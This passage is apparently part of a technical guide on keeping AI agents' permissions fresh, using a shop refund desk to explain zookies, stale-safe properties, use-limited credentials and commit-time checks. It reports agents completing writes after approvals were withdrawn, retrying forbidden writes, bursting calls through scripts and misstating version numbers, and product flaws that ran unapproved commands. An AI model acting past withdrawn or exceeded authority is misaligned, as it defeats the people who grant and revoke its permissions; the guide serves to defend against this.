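| 11:59:58 | The server updates its copy of the permission data, which lists agent 12 on a support case |
| 12:00:00 | A supervisor takes agent 12 off the case |
| 12:00:03 | A colleague adds the customer's bank details to the case file |
| 12:00:05 | Agent 12 asks to read the file, and the server uses its old copy and returns "allow" |

Agent 12 could read the file's older contents all morning, so reading them again does little extra harm. But it never had permission to see the bank details, which the colleague may have added only because agent 12 had left the case.

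A server can cause the same problem by applying two permission changes in the wrong order. In an example from Pang and colleagues, Alice removes Bob from a folder and then asks Charlie to move new documents into it. The documents inherit the folder's permissions, so if a server applies Charlie's change before Alice's, Bob can open them.

Alice may have asked Charlie by phone, so Zanzibar can't use its own messages to determine which change came first. It stores permissions in Spanner, a global database that gives every change a timestamp. If one change could have led to another, the earlier one gets the lower timestamp. Each check uses all the changes up to a chosen time and none after it, so no check can include Charlie's change without Alice's.

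A check could still use a time that is too early, such as 11:59:58. Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token called a zookie. In the shop, it would work like this:

1. When the colleague saves the bank details at 12:00:03, the case system asks Zanzibar whether the colleague may make this change. Zanzibar checks the latest permission data and returns "allow" with a zookie. The zookie contains a timestamp later than every permission change that could have led to this edit, including the removal of agent 12.
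2. The case system saves the zookie and the bank details in a single write.
3. When agent 12 asks to read the file, the case system sends the zookie with the check.
4. The server must use permission data from 12:00:03 or later. Its own copy is too old, so it gets newer data from another region and returns "deny".

Zanzibar would not need zookies if every check used the latest data, but then every check would need slow trips between regions. A zookie only requires the check to use data at least as fresh as the content. This seldom causes a trip to another region, since in a week of traffic, checks with zookies more than ten seconds old outnumbered checks with newer zookies by about 100 to 1. Zanzibar also rounds the time of a check up to a coarser unit, such as one or ten seconds, so that many checks can share cached results. Rounding up is safe because it never makes the data older.

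The zookie doesn't protect content that nobody has changed. If the case file hasn't changed since the morning, its zookie is old too, and agent 12 can read the file until the server's copy catches up. Zanzibar is stricter about changes to content, which it always checks against the latest data, as in step 1. A refund is also a change, so the shop should treat it like an edit.

### Tokens for rules, and the default settings

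Pang and colleagues describe the zookie's guarantee as applying to permission data. Zanzibar stores its rules separately, and each server loads them independently. For each request, Zanzibar picks a moment from a range for which every server in the cluster has loaded the rules, and all the servers use the rules from that moment. This prevents two servers from applying different rules to one request, but those rules may not be the newest. If the shop copied this design and wrote the $50 limit into a rule, it would need a separate check on the rule's version.

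*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes such a check. It resembles the version check of Wang and colleagues, but the number in each authorization, called an epoch, goes up only when a change alters what the agent may do, so tidying up a rule need not cancel every authorization.

But a gate that has missed a change doesn't have the current epoch. The shop can partly fix this by attaching a policy version number to requests, much like a zookie. Suppose gate 3 refuses the kettle refund under version 42, and the orchestrator attaches "42" to the agent's later requests. If the agent tries again through gate 7, which still has version 41, the gate can detect that its rules are out of date and fetch version 42 before it decides. The orchestrator has to attach the number because the model might leave it out. If the agent goes to gate 7 first, its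 request won't carry the "42", and gate 7 will still approve the $80 refund.

AuthZed's open-source system SpiceDB offers similar tokens called ZedTokens, which AuthZed's *Secure authorization logic requires data consistency* presents as the counterpart of zookies. For each check, the caller can choose data at least as fresh as a token, data from an exact moment, the latest data or whatever is fastest. The default is whatever is fastest, and AuthZed warns that using only this setting can leave a window for the new-enemy problem. OpenFGA, another open-source system, also answers from its cache by default when it can, according to its *Query Consistency Modes*. A team that keeps either default is choosing speed over freshness, perhaps without realising it.

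ZedTokens also prevent stale denies. If the supervisor's change returns a token and the next check includes it, that check must take agent 12's new case into account. AuthZed recommends tokens for most production systems, and using the latest data for every check only as a quick solution or where there are few requests. A desk that pays a few hundred refunds a day makes few requests, so it can use the latest data for payments and avoid passing tokens around.

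### Weak and strong stale safety

*Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing* (Krishnan, Niu and colleagues, 2008) gives a more general way to state how fresh a decision must be. The setting is a group whose members share encrypted documents and can read them offline. Each member's machine keeps a copy of the member's permissions and refreshes it from a central server at intervals.

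An ordinary check on such a machine combines permissions from the last refresh with newer facts, such as a document's date, so it can allow access that the centre never authorized. For example, suppose an administrator removes a member just after a refresh, and somebody then adds a document to the group. The machine still has the old membership list, so it opens the new document for the removed member.

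Krishnan and colleagues define two properties that rule this out. Under the weak stale-safe property, an action may go ahead only if a refresh, either before or after the request, has confirmed that the action was authorized. Under the strong property, the refresh must come after the request and before the action. Both properties also block the action if any refresh in the meantime shows that it is forbidden.

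Suppose gate 3 refreshes at 11:59:30 and gets the $500 limit. The manager cuts the limit to $50 at noon, and agent 12 requests the $80 kettle refund at 12:00:10. Under the weak property, the gate pays, because the refund was authorized at 11:59:30. If the customer had placed the order at 11:59:50, after that refresh, the gate would have to refresh again first, since nobody could have authorized a refund for an order that didn't exist. Under the strong property, the gate has to refresh after 12:00:10 in either case, so it gets the new limit and refuses the refund.

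Each property also has a timed version, which limits how old the confirmation and the request can be. If the shop accepts confirmations up to 30 seconds old, the one from 11:59:30 is too old by 12:00:10, so even the timed weak property requires a refresh. Under the timed strong property, a confirmation made at 12:00:11 also can't cover a payment that waits in a queue until 12:30.

Krishnan and colleagues consider both properties usable for reading, and the weak one has the advantage of allowing offline work. They warn that the weak property can be risky for changes, because others may act on a change before anyone can undo it. In their example, a removed member adds malicious code that other members then run. A refund is at least as hard to undo, so it calls for the strong property.

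The strong property normally requires a trip to the centre for every action. At the refund desk, the gate already makes that trip for every refund, to reserve money from the daily cap. It can send its policy version with the reservation, and the central counter can reject the request if the version is old. The refund then meets the strong property without a second trip, as long as rule changes reach the counter before anything else. The manager could still change the limit between the reservation and the payment, and only a second check just before the payment can narrow that gap.

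### Counting unauthorized actions

Many actions are too small or too frequent to check afresh each time. For these, the shop can at least work out how many actions an agent could take after losing its permission. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives an upper bound on that number for each of four methods of withdrawing a permission. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, adapted the four methods from ones that keep processors' memory caches consistent.

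The bounds use the agent's speed, which is the number of actions it takes per unit of time. Parakhin tested them in a simulation that measures time in ticks. One agent takes 100 actions per tick, and the authority withdraws its credential at the start:

| Method | Bound on unauthorized actions | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority pushes a revocation to the agent | Speed × network delay | Delay of 5 ticks | 500 |
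| The credential expires | Speed × lifetime | Lifetime of 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| The agent rechecks its permission at intervals | Speed × (network delay + interval) | Interval of 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| The credential allows *n* uses | *n* | *n* = 50 | 50 |

The last bound holds because each action uses up one of the *n* uses. If the agent has used *k* of them when the authority withdraws the permission, it can take at most *n* − *k* more actions before it has to ask for a new credential, which the authority refuses. The agent therefore takes at most *n* unauthorized actions, however fast it works.

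All ten runs of this simulation gave identical results because the agent's speed never varied. The simulation confirms the arithmetic but can't show how a real agent behaves. Lee and Lee's measurements on working software support the formula for lifetimes, since their gate let through about 20 unauthorized actions per second of lifetime at both settings.

All four bounds start when the authority withdraws the permission. If the shop takes an hour to notice that someone is misusing agent 12, the bounds don't include the damage done in that hour.

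### Where the 120-fold reduction comes from

Parakhin calls the 120-fold drop in unauthorized actions, from 6,000 to 50, the central result, but its size depends on the simulation's settings. At 100 actions per tick, a credential limited to 50 uses runs out in half a tick, so it allows as many unauthorized actions as one that expires after half a tick. The simulation compared it with a credential that lasts 60 ticks, which is 120 times as long. With a limit of 6,000 uses, the two credentials would have allowed the same number of unauthorized actions.

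An agent has to renew a short-lived credential often, whether it expires after a set time or a set number of uses. Parakhin puts this overhead at 2%, because one in every 50 operations needs a renewal, which takes a tick. That figure measures the share of operations rather than time. If the agent performs 50 operations in half a tick and then waits a tick for its next credential, they take 1.5 ticks instead of 0.5, and the whole task takes three times as long. The simulation leaves out this wait, since its agent renews within the same tick.

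The agent can avoid waiting if it requests credentials early. At this speed, it needs three credentials in rotation, using one while it renews the other two. If the authority has already issued all three when it withdraws the permission, the agent can take up to 150 unauthorized actions instead of 50.

Parakhin also reports a 184-fold reduction from a test in which software detects strange behaviour and automatically withdraws the permission. The expiring credential in that test lasted 3,000 ticks, but the simulation ran for only 300, so the credential could never expire. An agent that rechecked its permission every 10 ticks took about 11 unauthorized actions, compared with 16 for the agent with a use limit.

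### When the agent's speed is unknown

The remaining argument for use limits is that they work even when the agent's speed is unknown, and an AI agent's speed can change suddenly. Suppose agent 12 takes one action every 2 seconds. If its credential lasts 60 seconds, it can take 30 actions after the shop withdraws its permission, which may seem acceptable. But if the agent writes a script that makes 100 calls a second with the same credential, it can take 6,000. A credential limited to 30 uses allows 30 actions in both cases, and the script uses them up in 0.3 seconds.

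A rate limit is another solution. If the gate accepts at most one action a second from each agent, a credential with a 60-second lifetime allows about 60 actions, even if the agent runs a script. Parakhin advises against using credentials that expire for any agent that takes more than about ten actions a second. This advice seems too strict where the gate enforces a rate limit or where the lifetime is a fraction of a second.

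Use limits do poorly when agents are slow. An agent that issues one refund an hour could keep using a ten-use credential for ten hours. In another of Parakhin's simulations, ten agents in a chain of delegation each acted in about half of the ticks. Credentials with 60 uses led to an average of 32 unauthorized actions, slightly more than the 30 with expiring credentials, while pushed revocations led to 15. Adding an expiry time to a use-limited credential caps unauthorized actions at *n* or speed × lifetime, whichever is smaller.

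The bound also applies to each credential individually, so if all 200 agents have ten uses each, they can take 2,000 actions between them after a rule change. If 20 gates count uses of the same credential separately, the credential can be used 200 times instead of ten, so the gates have to coordinate, as they do for single-use approvals.

### Limiting the damage as well as the number

Ten unauthorized refunds cost the shop $500 at the new limit but $5,000 at the old one. As Parakhin acknowledges, a use limit restricts the number of actions but not their effect, and an attacker can choose the most harmful actions available. Withdrawing a credential also does not erase what the agent has already read.

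One use can also set off many later actions. For example, an agent could schedule a job that issues refunds all night. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that revoking a token does not revoke the credentials derived from it or stop work that another system has already accepted.

The shop can limit the damage by making the credential more specific. In the design from *Insuring Every Action* (2026), the model never gets direct access to the refund service. It proposes an action and, if the system approves, the software that carries it out receives a signed token for that action alone. The token contains a hash of the exact action, the policy version, an expiry time and the maximum reserve the system may set aside to cover the action's risk. If conditions change and the action needs a larger reserve, the token no longer works. The system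 must then reassess the action, take a safer default action or escalate.

A simpler version for the refund desk is a credential that limits the total dollars refunded. With ten uses and a $100 limit, agent 12 could issue ten refunds of $10 or two of $50, but it couldn't refund $5,000 over those ten uses. The gate would subtract each refund from the limit, as it does with its share of a spending cap.

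### What use limits cost in practice

The best measurements of use-limited tokens come from *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), a system that controls which AI agents may contact each other. Each token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. A central service, the Provider, holds each user's list of agents that may contact the user's own agent. An agent that wants to contact another gets a one-time key from the Provider and exchanges it with the other agent for a token. It can then send requests directly until the token expires or reaches its request limit. After that it needs a new key from the Provider, which refuses if the user has blocked the agent.

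Each renewal takes one round trip to the Provider plus about 7 ms of cryptography. For *m* requests and a quota of *Q* requests per token, the added time is:

added time = (round trip + 7 ms) × (*m* ÷ *Q*, rounded up)

With one agent in Asia, the other in Europe and the Provider in the western United States, a token with a quota of ten added 0.165 seconds to a task. The fastest task, in which two agents compiled an expense report from their emails, took about 28 seconds, so the token added just under 0.6%. For a task of 100 requests, the formula gives these times at the same distance:

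| Requests per token | Renewals | Added time | Most requests with one misused token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16.5 seconds | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.65 seconds | 10 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.33 seconds | 50 |

Raising the quota from one request per token to ten saves nearly 15 seconds, but raising it from ten to 50 saves only another 1.3 seconds and lets a misused token make five times as many requests. A quota of around ten therefore looks sensible for agents this far from the Provider. Agents in the same region as the Provider could have a smaller one.

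These delays are small because the language models are slow. A script that makes 100 calls a second would use up ten requests in 0.1 seconds and then wait 0.165 seconds for the next token, so the quota would also slow it to about 38 calls a second.

The central service must also handle the renewals. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) reported in a conference talk that a Provider divided among seven groups of servers supported about 270 million agents with 24-hour tokens, the longest lifetime they tested. That is about 187,500 renewals a minute. With one-minute tokens, the same servers would support only about 187,500 agents, still far more than the shop's 200.

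SAGA shows that use limits can be enforced with acceptable overhead, but it doesn't measure how much harm they prevent. Syros and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack. The system blocked seven, and in the eighth, an attacker with a valid token could send requests until the token ran out. An attacker who takes over an agent also gets every token it already holds. With a quota of ten requests per token, tokens for 20 other agents would allow 200 requests. The quota covers messages between agents, not what the receiving agent does with them. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that SAGA treats permission to contact an agent separately from authorization of the requests that follow.

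### Setting lifetimes by risk

A team can set both limits for each kind of action from the loss it is willing to accept:

1. Decide how much one agent may cost the shop after it loses a permission.
2. Divide this by the largest loss from a single action and round down. The result is the number of uses. If it is zero, the action needs a fresh check every time.
3. Decide how long a withdrawn permission may stay usable. Subtract the longest time a change can take to reach the service that issues credentials. The rest is the lifetime.
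4. Multiply the loss from step 1 by the number of agents that one rule change can affect. If the total is too high, lower the number of uses.
5. Compare the time for a renewal with the time the agent works between renewals.

Suppose the agents may also send customers $5 vouchers, which don't count towards the daily cap. The shop accepts a loss of $50 from one agent, so each credential can be used to send ten vouchers. The shop wants withdrawn permissions to end within five minutes, and the issuing service polls for changes every minute, so each credential lasts four minutes. An agent working at its normal pace will rarely send ten vouchers in that time, so the credential usually expires first. A runaway script reaches the ten-voucher limit almost at once and costs the shop $50.

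In step 4, if the manager bans vouchers altogether, 200 agents with ten uses each could still send $10,000 worth. If the shop will tolerate at most $1,000 worth, each agent can have only one use. Alternatively, the shop can keep the ten uses and send the ban through its fast channel for revocations. That would normally stop most of the vouchers, but up to $10,000 worth could still go out if the channel fails. Waiting 0.165 seconds for renewal every four minutes adds less than 0.1% to the running time.

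The same steps give very different limits for other actions. The figures here are only examples:

| Action | Harm from one stale allow | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a delivery date | The agent sees one order it shouldn't | 100 uses or 10 minutes |
| Send a $5 voucher | $5 | 10 uses or 4 minutes |
| Read a case file with bank details | Nobody can undo the disclosure | A check at least as fresh as the file |
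| Issue a refund | Up to $50, or $500 under the old limit | A fresh check, combined with the reservation from the daily cap |
| Open a firewall port | An attacker may get into the network | A fresh check and a token for that change alone |

Shorter credential lifetimes prevent more actions from being allowed under stale rules, but they also make agents depend more on the service that issues the credentials. If credentials last four minutes, no agent can send a voucher once that service has been down for four minutes.

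## Checking again at the moment an action takes effect

A check against the latest rules can still be out of date by the time a refund is paid. Suppose the manager approves the $80 kettle refund as an exception at 12:20. Agent 12 reads the approval, looks up the order and drafts a message to the customer. At 12:21 the manager hears that the courier has already compensated the customer, and withdraws the approval. At 12:22 the agent sends the refund request, and the payment service pays $80 and reports success.

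Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. In the classic case, a program checks that it may write to a file, an attacker swaps the file for another, and the program writes to the wrong one. AI agents leave longer gaps between the check and the action because the model has to generate text between tool calls, and an action may wait hours for a person's approval.

The remedy is to check again at the commit point, the last moment when the system can still withhold an action's effect. In the kettle example, that is just before the payment service releases the money.

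### Narrowing the gap and closing it

Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first study of this failure in AI agents. They started with 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, chat and office work, and dropped those that tested prompt injection or needed only one tool call. They judged 56 of the remaining 66 vulnerable, because an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it being unchanged.

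They then tried three defences:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls recognised 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's model solutions, and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Merging two tools into one cut the average time between the two steps from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

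With all three in place, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs on 66 tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of security research on coding agents, lists only one other paper devoted to the problem. That paper found the problem in ten open-source browser agents.

Merging the tools shortened the gap the most, but 0.07 seconds remained. Whether that matters depends on what causes the change. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested a program that rechecked a database record just before writing to it. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of its attempts ended in an unsafe write. When the testers forced each change into the gap between the recheck and the write, 45.5% did, the same as with no check. A late recheck therefore protects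 against randomly timed changes, but not against an attacker who can time a change to fall in the gap.

To close the gap, the check and the write have to be atomic, meaning that they form a single step that no other change can interrupt. Suppose the payment service keeps a record of each refund, including its approval, in its own database. It can then release a refund with one conditional command:

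```
UPDATE refunds
SET status = 'released'
WHERE id = 7001
  AND status = 'pending'
  AND approval = 'valid';
```

The database makes the change only if every condition holds at that moment. If the manager has withdrawn the approval, the command changes nothing and the customer gets no money. Once the command has succeeded, repeating it changes nothing because the status is no longer "pending". In 3,520 scripted attempts, Zheng and colleagues recorded no unsafe writes with commands of this kind.

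### Version numbers and conditions

The command could instead check a version number that goes up whenever anyone edits the record. This check is simpler to write, but any edit makes it fail. If a colleague adds a note to the kettle refund while agent 12 is working, the version changes and the payment service refuses a valid refund.

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect on 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role. For each type of check, they made 1,600 changes that did not affect whether the operation was safe. Checking the record's version blocked 80% of the operations, checking a single counter for the whole system blocked all of them, and checking the actual conditions blocked none. Each check took less than 0.2 ms at the median, so speed is not a reason to choose one over another.

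The condition check, however, missed dangers that its conditions did not cover. When the testers added five of these, such as an expired approval or a quota that another job had used up, it caught none of them in any trial, while the version check caught the three that changed the record itself. A version check may be the better choice for a rare, high-stakes action, because a needless refusal does little harm compared with an unforeseen mistake.

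The version number must come from the software that served the record to the agent, not from the model. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen. If a wrong number happens to match the record's new version, the check passes. Across three models, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the model supplied the number, and none did when the software kept it.

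Agents also retried forbidden writes less often when the refusal was more specific. They retried in 48.2% of cases when they learned only that the version had changed and could read only a copy that might be out of date, compared with 1.6% when they learned which condition had failed and its current value.

### Five kinds of evidence for one action

A check at the commit point needs a list of what to verify. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gives one under the name commit-time authorization. It requires at least one complete and current justification for the exact action, made up of as many as five kinds of evidence:

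| Evidence | What must be true at the commit point | For the kettle refund |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact action | The manager has not withdrawn the exception |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The refund record is still at version 7 |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps have finished | The fraud check has returned its result |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action | The order, the customer and the $80 are the same |
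| Eligibility | The action may still take this route | Nobody has cancelled agent 12's task |

The grant and the binding are always necessary. The other three depend on the action.

Different systems own these facts. The approval service records the grant, the payment service stores the record's version, and the orchestrator tracks whether the task is still running. Each system signs its own claim. The agent may carry a reference to this evidence but can't create or alter it.

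All the claims must also belong to the same justification. In Santos-Grueiro's example, a person gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8. Someone gives approval 4 for version 8 and later revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3. A system that checks each kind of evidence separately finds a live grant from approval 3 and a correct version number from approval 4. Both claims are genuine and current, so the change goes through, although no live approval covers version 8.

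In logical notation, with *J* for a justification and *k* for a kind of evidence, the two checks differ only in their order:

- safe: ∃*J* ∀*k*, one justification satisfies every kind of evidence
- unsafe: ∀*k* ∃*J*, every kind of evidence has some justification that satisfies it

The safe check requires every claim to name the justification it belongs to. Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that any justification that passes this check contains a live approval for the current version. The proof assumes that the owners sign honestly and never reuse an identifier, and that the policy requires a version. The mixed-up approval has appeared only in constructed cases, but a system that fetches each fact from a different service could easily produce it.

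An action can go ahead on one valid justification even if another is invalid. If the manager withdraws the exception for the kettle but the finance director has separately approved the same refund, the payment goes ahead on the director's approval.

### Failures in deployed products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for faults that vendors have since fixed in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval stayed in force after something it covered had changed. For example, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after a person approved it. In the other twelve, nothing changed after the approval, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. Cursor, for instance, showed the user a command but ran it with arguments that the display had hidden.

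Checking again whether the approval was still in effect would not have caught those twelve cases. Catching them required the binding, which compares the request in full with the approved action. OpenClaw accounts for 13 of the 17 advisories, so the collection shows that these faults occur but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause an action until a person approves it, but it doesn't read the approval or the outside state again when it resumes. Santos-Grueiro ran five models on ticket tasks in which the owner changed something during the pause. LangChain applied all 28 waiting writes without authorization. With one check added before the tool runs and another in the ticket service's database transaction, the system refused all 28.

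The models also caused the problem without any outside change. All five put two writes into one message, each approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, which invalidated the second approval, but LangChain applied the second write every time. At the refund desk, an agent could do the same with two refunds for one order if the manager had approved each on the assumption that the customer had received nothing yet.

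### Whether agents notice a withdrawn approval

If agents reliably stopped when an approval disappeared, the final check would matter less. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed another required fact. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. Each task ran with two different changes, which gave 36 runs per model and signal. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority:

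| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's row covers only the runs that it answered, since its provider blocked the others as possible cyber misuse.

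A notice works well for the stronger models, so the shop should send one whenever it withdraws an approval. A status tool helps only if the agent uses it, and GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12. A notice can also come too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, it had sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive.

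The protected version of the service let through no unauthorized writes, but this was almost guaranteed because it applied the same rule as the scoring. It also refused no valid writes in the runs without a change, which is a more informative result.

A team that measures only whether tasks are completed won't see these failures. In three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, the official scorer gave full credit to every change that an agent made after losing its approval.

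### When approval and payment have different owners

The conditional command works because the approval and the refund are in one database. If a separate service holds the approvals, the payment service can ask it whether the approval is still live, but the answer may be out of date a moment later. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation, a signed permission for one exact action that works once and soon expires. For the kettle, it works like this:

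1. Gate 3 asks the approval service for a reservation.
2. The approval service confirms that the manager's exception is still live. It then issues a reservation that contains the order, the amount, the version of the refund record, the policy version, an expiry time and a number that it never reuses.
3. The payment service compares the reservation with the request and with its own record. In a single database transaction, it marks the number as used and releases the money.

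Santos-Grueiro compared the reservation method with simpler ones in 300 runs, using separate approval and ticket services. A check on the ticket's version missed every withdrawn approval, because the ticket hadn't changed. Asking both services just before the write caught approvals the owner had already withdrawn, but not those withdrawn just after the check. The reservation method stopped both kinds.

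Like other signed tokens, a reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the approval. If each service's clock may be off by up to *ε*, the payment can happen no later than the reservation's lifetime plus 2*ε* after the approval service issues the reservation. This is a small version of the weak stale-safe property, so the lifetime should be as short as the network allows. With sixteen simultaneous requests for different records on two cloud machines, 96.75% finished within a lifetime of 100 ms, and all finished within 300 ms.

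When all sixteen requests targeted the same record, only one succeeded, whatever the lifetime. The first write changed the version, which made the other fifteen reservations useless. A shop that tied each reservation to the version of the day's total would have this problem all day, because every refund changes that total. It should tie the reservation to the individual refund and separately set the money aside from the daily cap.

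CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's software for selecting a complete justification, added less than 1 ms on average to a process that took 47–57 ms. The baseline was a simpler program that also used reservations, so this figure excludes the time the reservations take. An organization that makes no reservation calls today would have to add most of the 47–57 ms, which is under 2% of the time an agent takes if each action lasts 3 seconds.

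### The Sovereign Execution Broker

Infrastructure changes are harder to protect because a cloud provider, not the shop, carries them out. With He and Yu's broker, an agent first needs a signed certificate from a separate approval service. The broker, which alone can obtain credentials for making changes, then checks the certificate again before it acts:

- The signature is valid, the certificate hasn't expired, and the request matches it exactly.
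- The policy version in the certificate is the current one.
- The revocation counter hasn't gone up since approval.
- The target is still in the state that the approval relied on.
- Nobody has used the certificate before.
- The cloud provider, or a proxy in front of it, can enforce every limit in the certificate.

Suppose an agent has approval to open port 443 to a range of internal addresses, and someone retires that part of the network before the change takes effect. The policy version and the revocation counter have not changed, but the broker queries AWS, finds that the network has changed and refuses to open the port.

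The state check compares the relevant facts at approval with the same facts when the action takes effect, and allows a difference up to a set tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, the broker refused 4.2% of requests in a simulation with concurrent changes. Even an edited description counted as a difference, so this setting causes the same overblocking as version numbers.

He and Yu tested the broker against nine kinds of attack and fault, including reused certificates, old policy versions and altered requests. It blocked all 1,000 cases of each. Since He and Yu designed both the attacks and the checks, this shows that the checks work as written, but not that the tests cover every kind of attack or fault. The crash tests are more informative. In 25 crashes before the broker had called the provider, no change went through. In 25 crashes during or after the call, the broker used a unique request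 number to find out whether the change had happened. It recorded every outcome correctly and did not repeat any change.

The broker narrows the gap but doesn't close it. It reads the revocation counter from a copy that may be five seconds old. After querying the target's state, it spends a median of 47 ms obtaining a credential from AWS, and it doesn't notice changes during that time. The provider's answer may also lag behind the true state. An AWS credential lasts at least 15 minutes, so the broker has to limit it to the approved operation in case someone steals it.

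### Approvals that wait

The gap between approving an action and carrying it out is longest when the action waits in a queue. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the payment goes out.

Dispatch-time control separates an approval, which records what someone decided, from an allowance, which permits acting on that decision now. The controller stores every fact used in the decision. When a new event changes one of those facts, the controller cancels the allowance and decides again. It makes a last check just before the action is dispatched, and no event can enter its log between that check and the dispatch.

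An allowance stays cancelled even if the old value returns. Suppose the manager cuts the refund limit to $50 at noon and restores it to $500 at 15:00. An $80 refund allowed at 11:50 still needs a new decision, whereas a check on the current conditions would let it through. The extra decision is probably unnecessary for a restored limit. It makes more sense for a damage estimate, where two revisions in a day suggest that somebody should look at the claim.

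Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases. Their controller found all 15 approvals that had gone stale, held 14 of the actions and arranged compensation for one that had already been sent. The system they compared it with never checked an approval twice, so it could not have found any. The added human review is a more informative result, with the share of actions sent to a person rising from 5 of 43 to 14 of 43 and one of the 15 cases without a fault waiting for a decision it didn't need.

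Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) reached a similar rule from failures in running software. In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, they require any component that relies on an earlier approval or on stored data, which they call the consumer, to confirm that the approval or data is still valid at the time of use. In one live test with a coding agent, a session asked to write to a file and waited for approval. Meanwhile, a second session changed the file. When the first session's approval came through, the software confirmed that nobody had revoked the approval, then overwrote the second session's changes.

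Software needs to check separately whether an approval has been revoked and whether the file has changed since the approval was given. Tests that only cancel permissions won't reveal that the second check is missing. When Zhang and colleagues tied each approval to the file's revision number, the software blocked all 160 conflicting writes in a controlled test and applied all 140 valid ones. An expiry time can't replace this check, because a limit long enough for careful review also leaves time for a quick edit.

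The same paper shows that outdated data can corrupt the request itself. Servers that run language models store partial results to avoid processing the same text twice. After a failure interrupted the loading of these results, the server still listed the missing part as complete. The model working for the next customer then produced a well-formed tool call that named the wrong customer in all ten runs, though the test didn't execute the calls. A gate can catch this error by comparing the customer named in the call with the identity in a signed credential.

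A waiting approval may also depend on a shared total. Suppose $9,800 of the daily cap has been used, and a $150 refund under the old limit is waiting for the manager. While the manager reads the case, other agents refund another $100. The two remedies in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* are to set the money aside when the request goes to the manager or to check the total again when the answer arrives. Setting it aside ensures that an approved refund can go ahead, but makes the $150 unavailable for other refunds until the manager answers.

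The designs differ mainly in which late change can still get past them:

| Design | Where the last check happens | Late change that it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional command | Inside the database write | A change in another table or system |
| Single-use reservation | At the approval service, then inside the write | A withdrawal during the reservation's lifetime |
| Sovereign Execution Broker | Just before the call to the cloud provider | A revocation in the last five seconds, or a change after the state query |
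| Dispatch-time control | As the action leaves the controller | A change before the outside service finishes the action |
| Revision-bound approval | Inside the write, if the check and the write are atomic | A change to anything other than the target |

### Where a final check fails

A final check can only stop actions that pass through it. *CONTINUITY* (2026), another design for a final check, lists routes that teams overlook, including browser automation, shell commands, remote agents and recovery procedures. When a test left one such route open, the action went through even though every check on the normal route still worked. The paper recommends testing which routes can produce an effect, not just the registered tools. The refund desk would have to look for every way to send a customer money, including the payment provider's own website and any script that retries failed payments.

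The check also ignores any fact that the policy leaves out. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested a final check on changes to facts that it covered. The check blocked all 4,403 invalid actions and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. On a wider set of 2,560 attacks that came with *CONTINUITY*, the same software let 25% take effect, because that set also targeted facts the check didn't cover, such as where a piece of data had come from.

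*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) suggests starting the final check with five items: the exact thing that will change, the policy version, the authority and whether anyone has revoked it, the single-use approval, and the scope of the action. Each team has to add checks specific to its own business. For example, if a customer has already reclaimed the $80 through their bank, a refund would still pass all five checks and the customer would be paid twice, unless the shop also checks for reversed card payments.

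Some outside services don't let a caller combine a check with an action. A payment provider may accept an order to pay $80 but not an order to pay $80 only if the manager's approval is still valid. For such services, *AID-Guard* (2026) moves the commit point to a step that the shop controls. The shop's database checks the approval and records the payment attempt in one transaction. The shop then sends the request to the provider with a unique number, so that a retry can't pay twice. If the manager withdraws the approval before the database records the attempt, the refund stops. A later withdrawal doesn't stop it, even if the money hasn't moved yet, so the shop should send the request as soon as it has recorded the attempt.

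## Deciding which checks an agent must wait for

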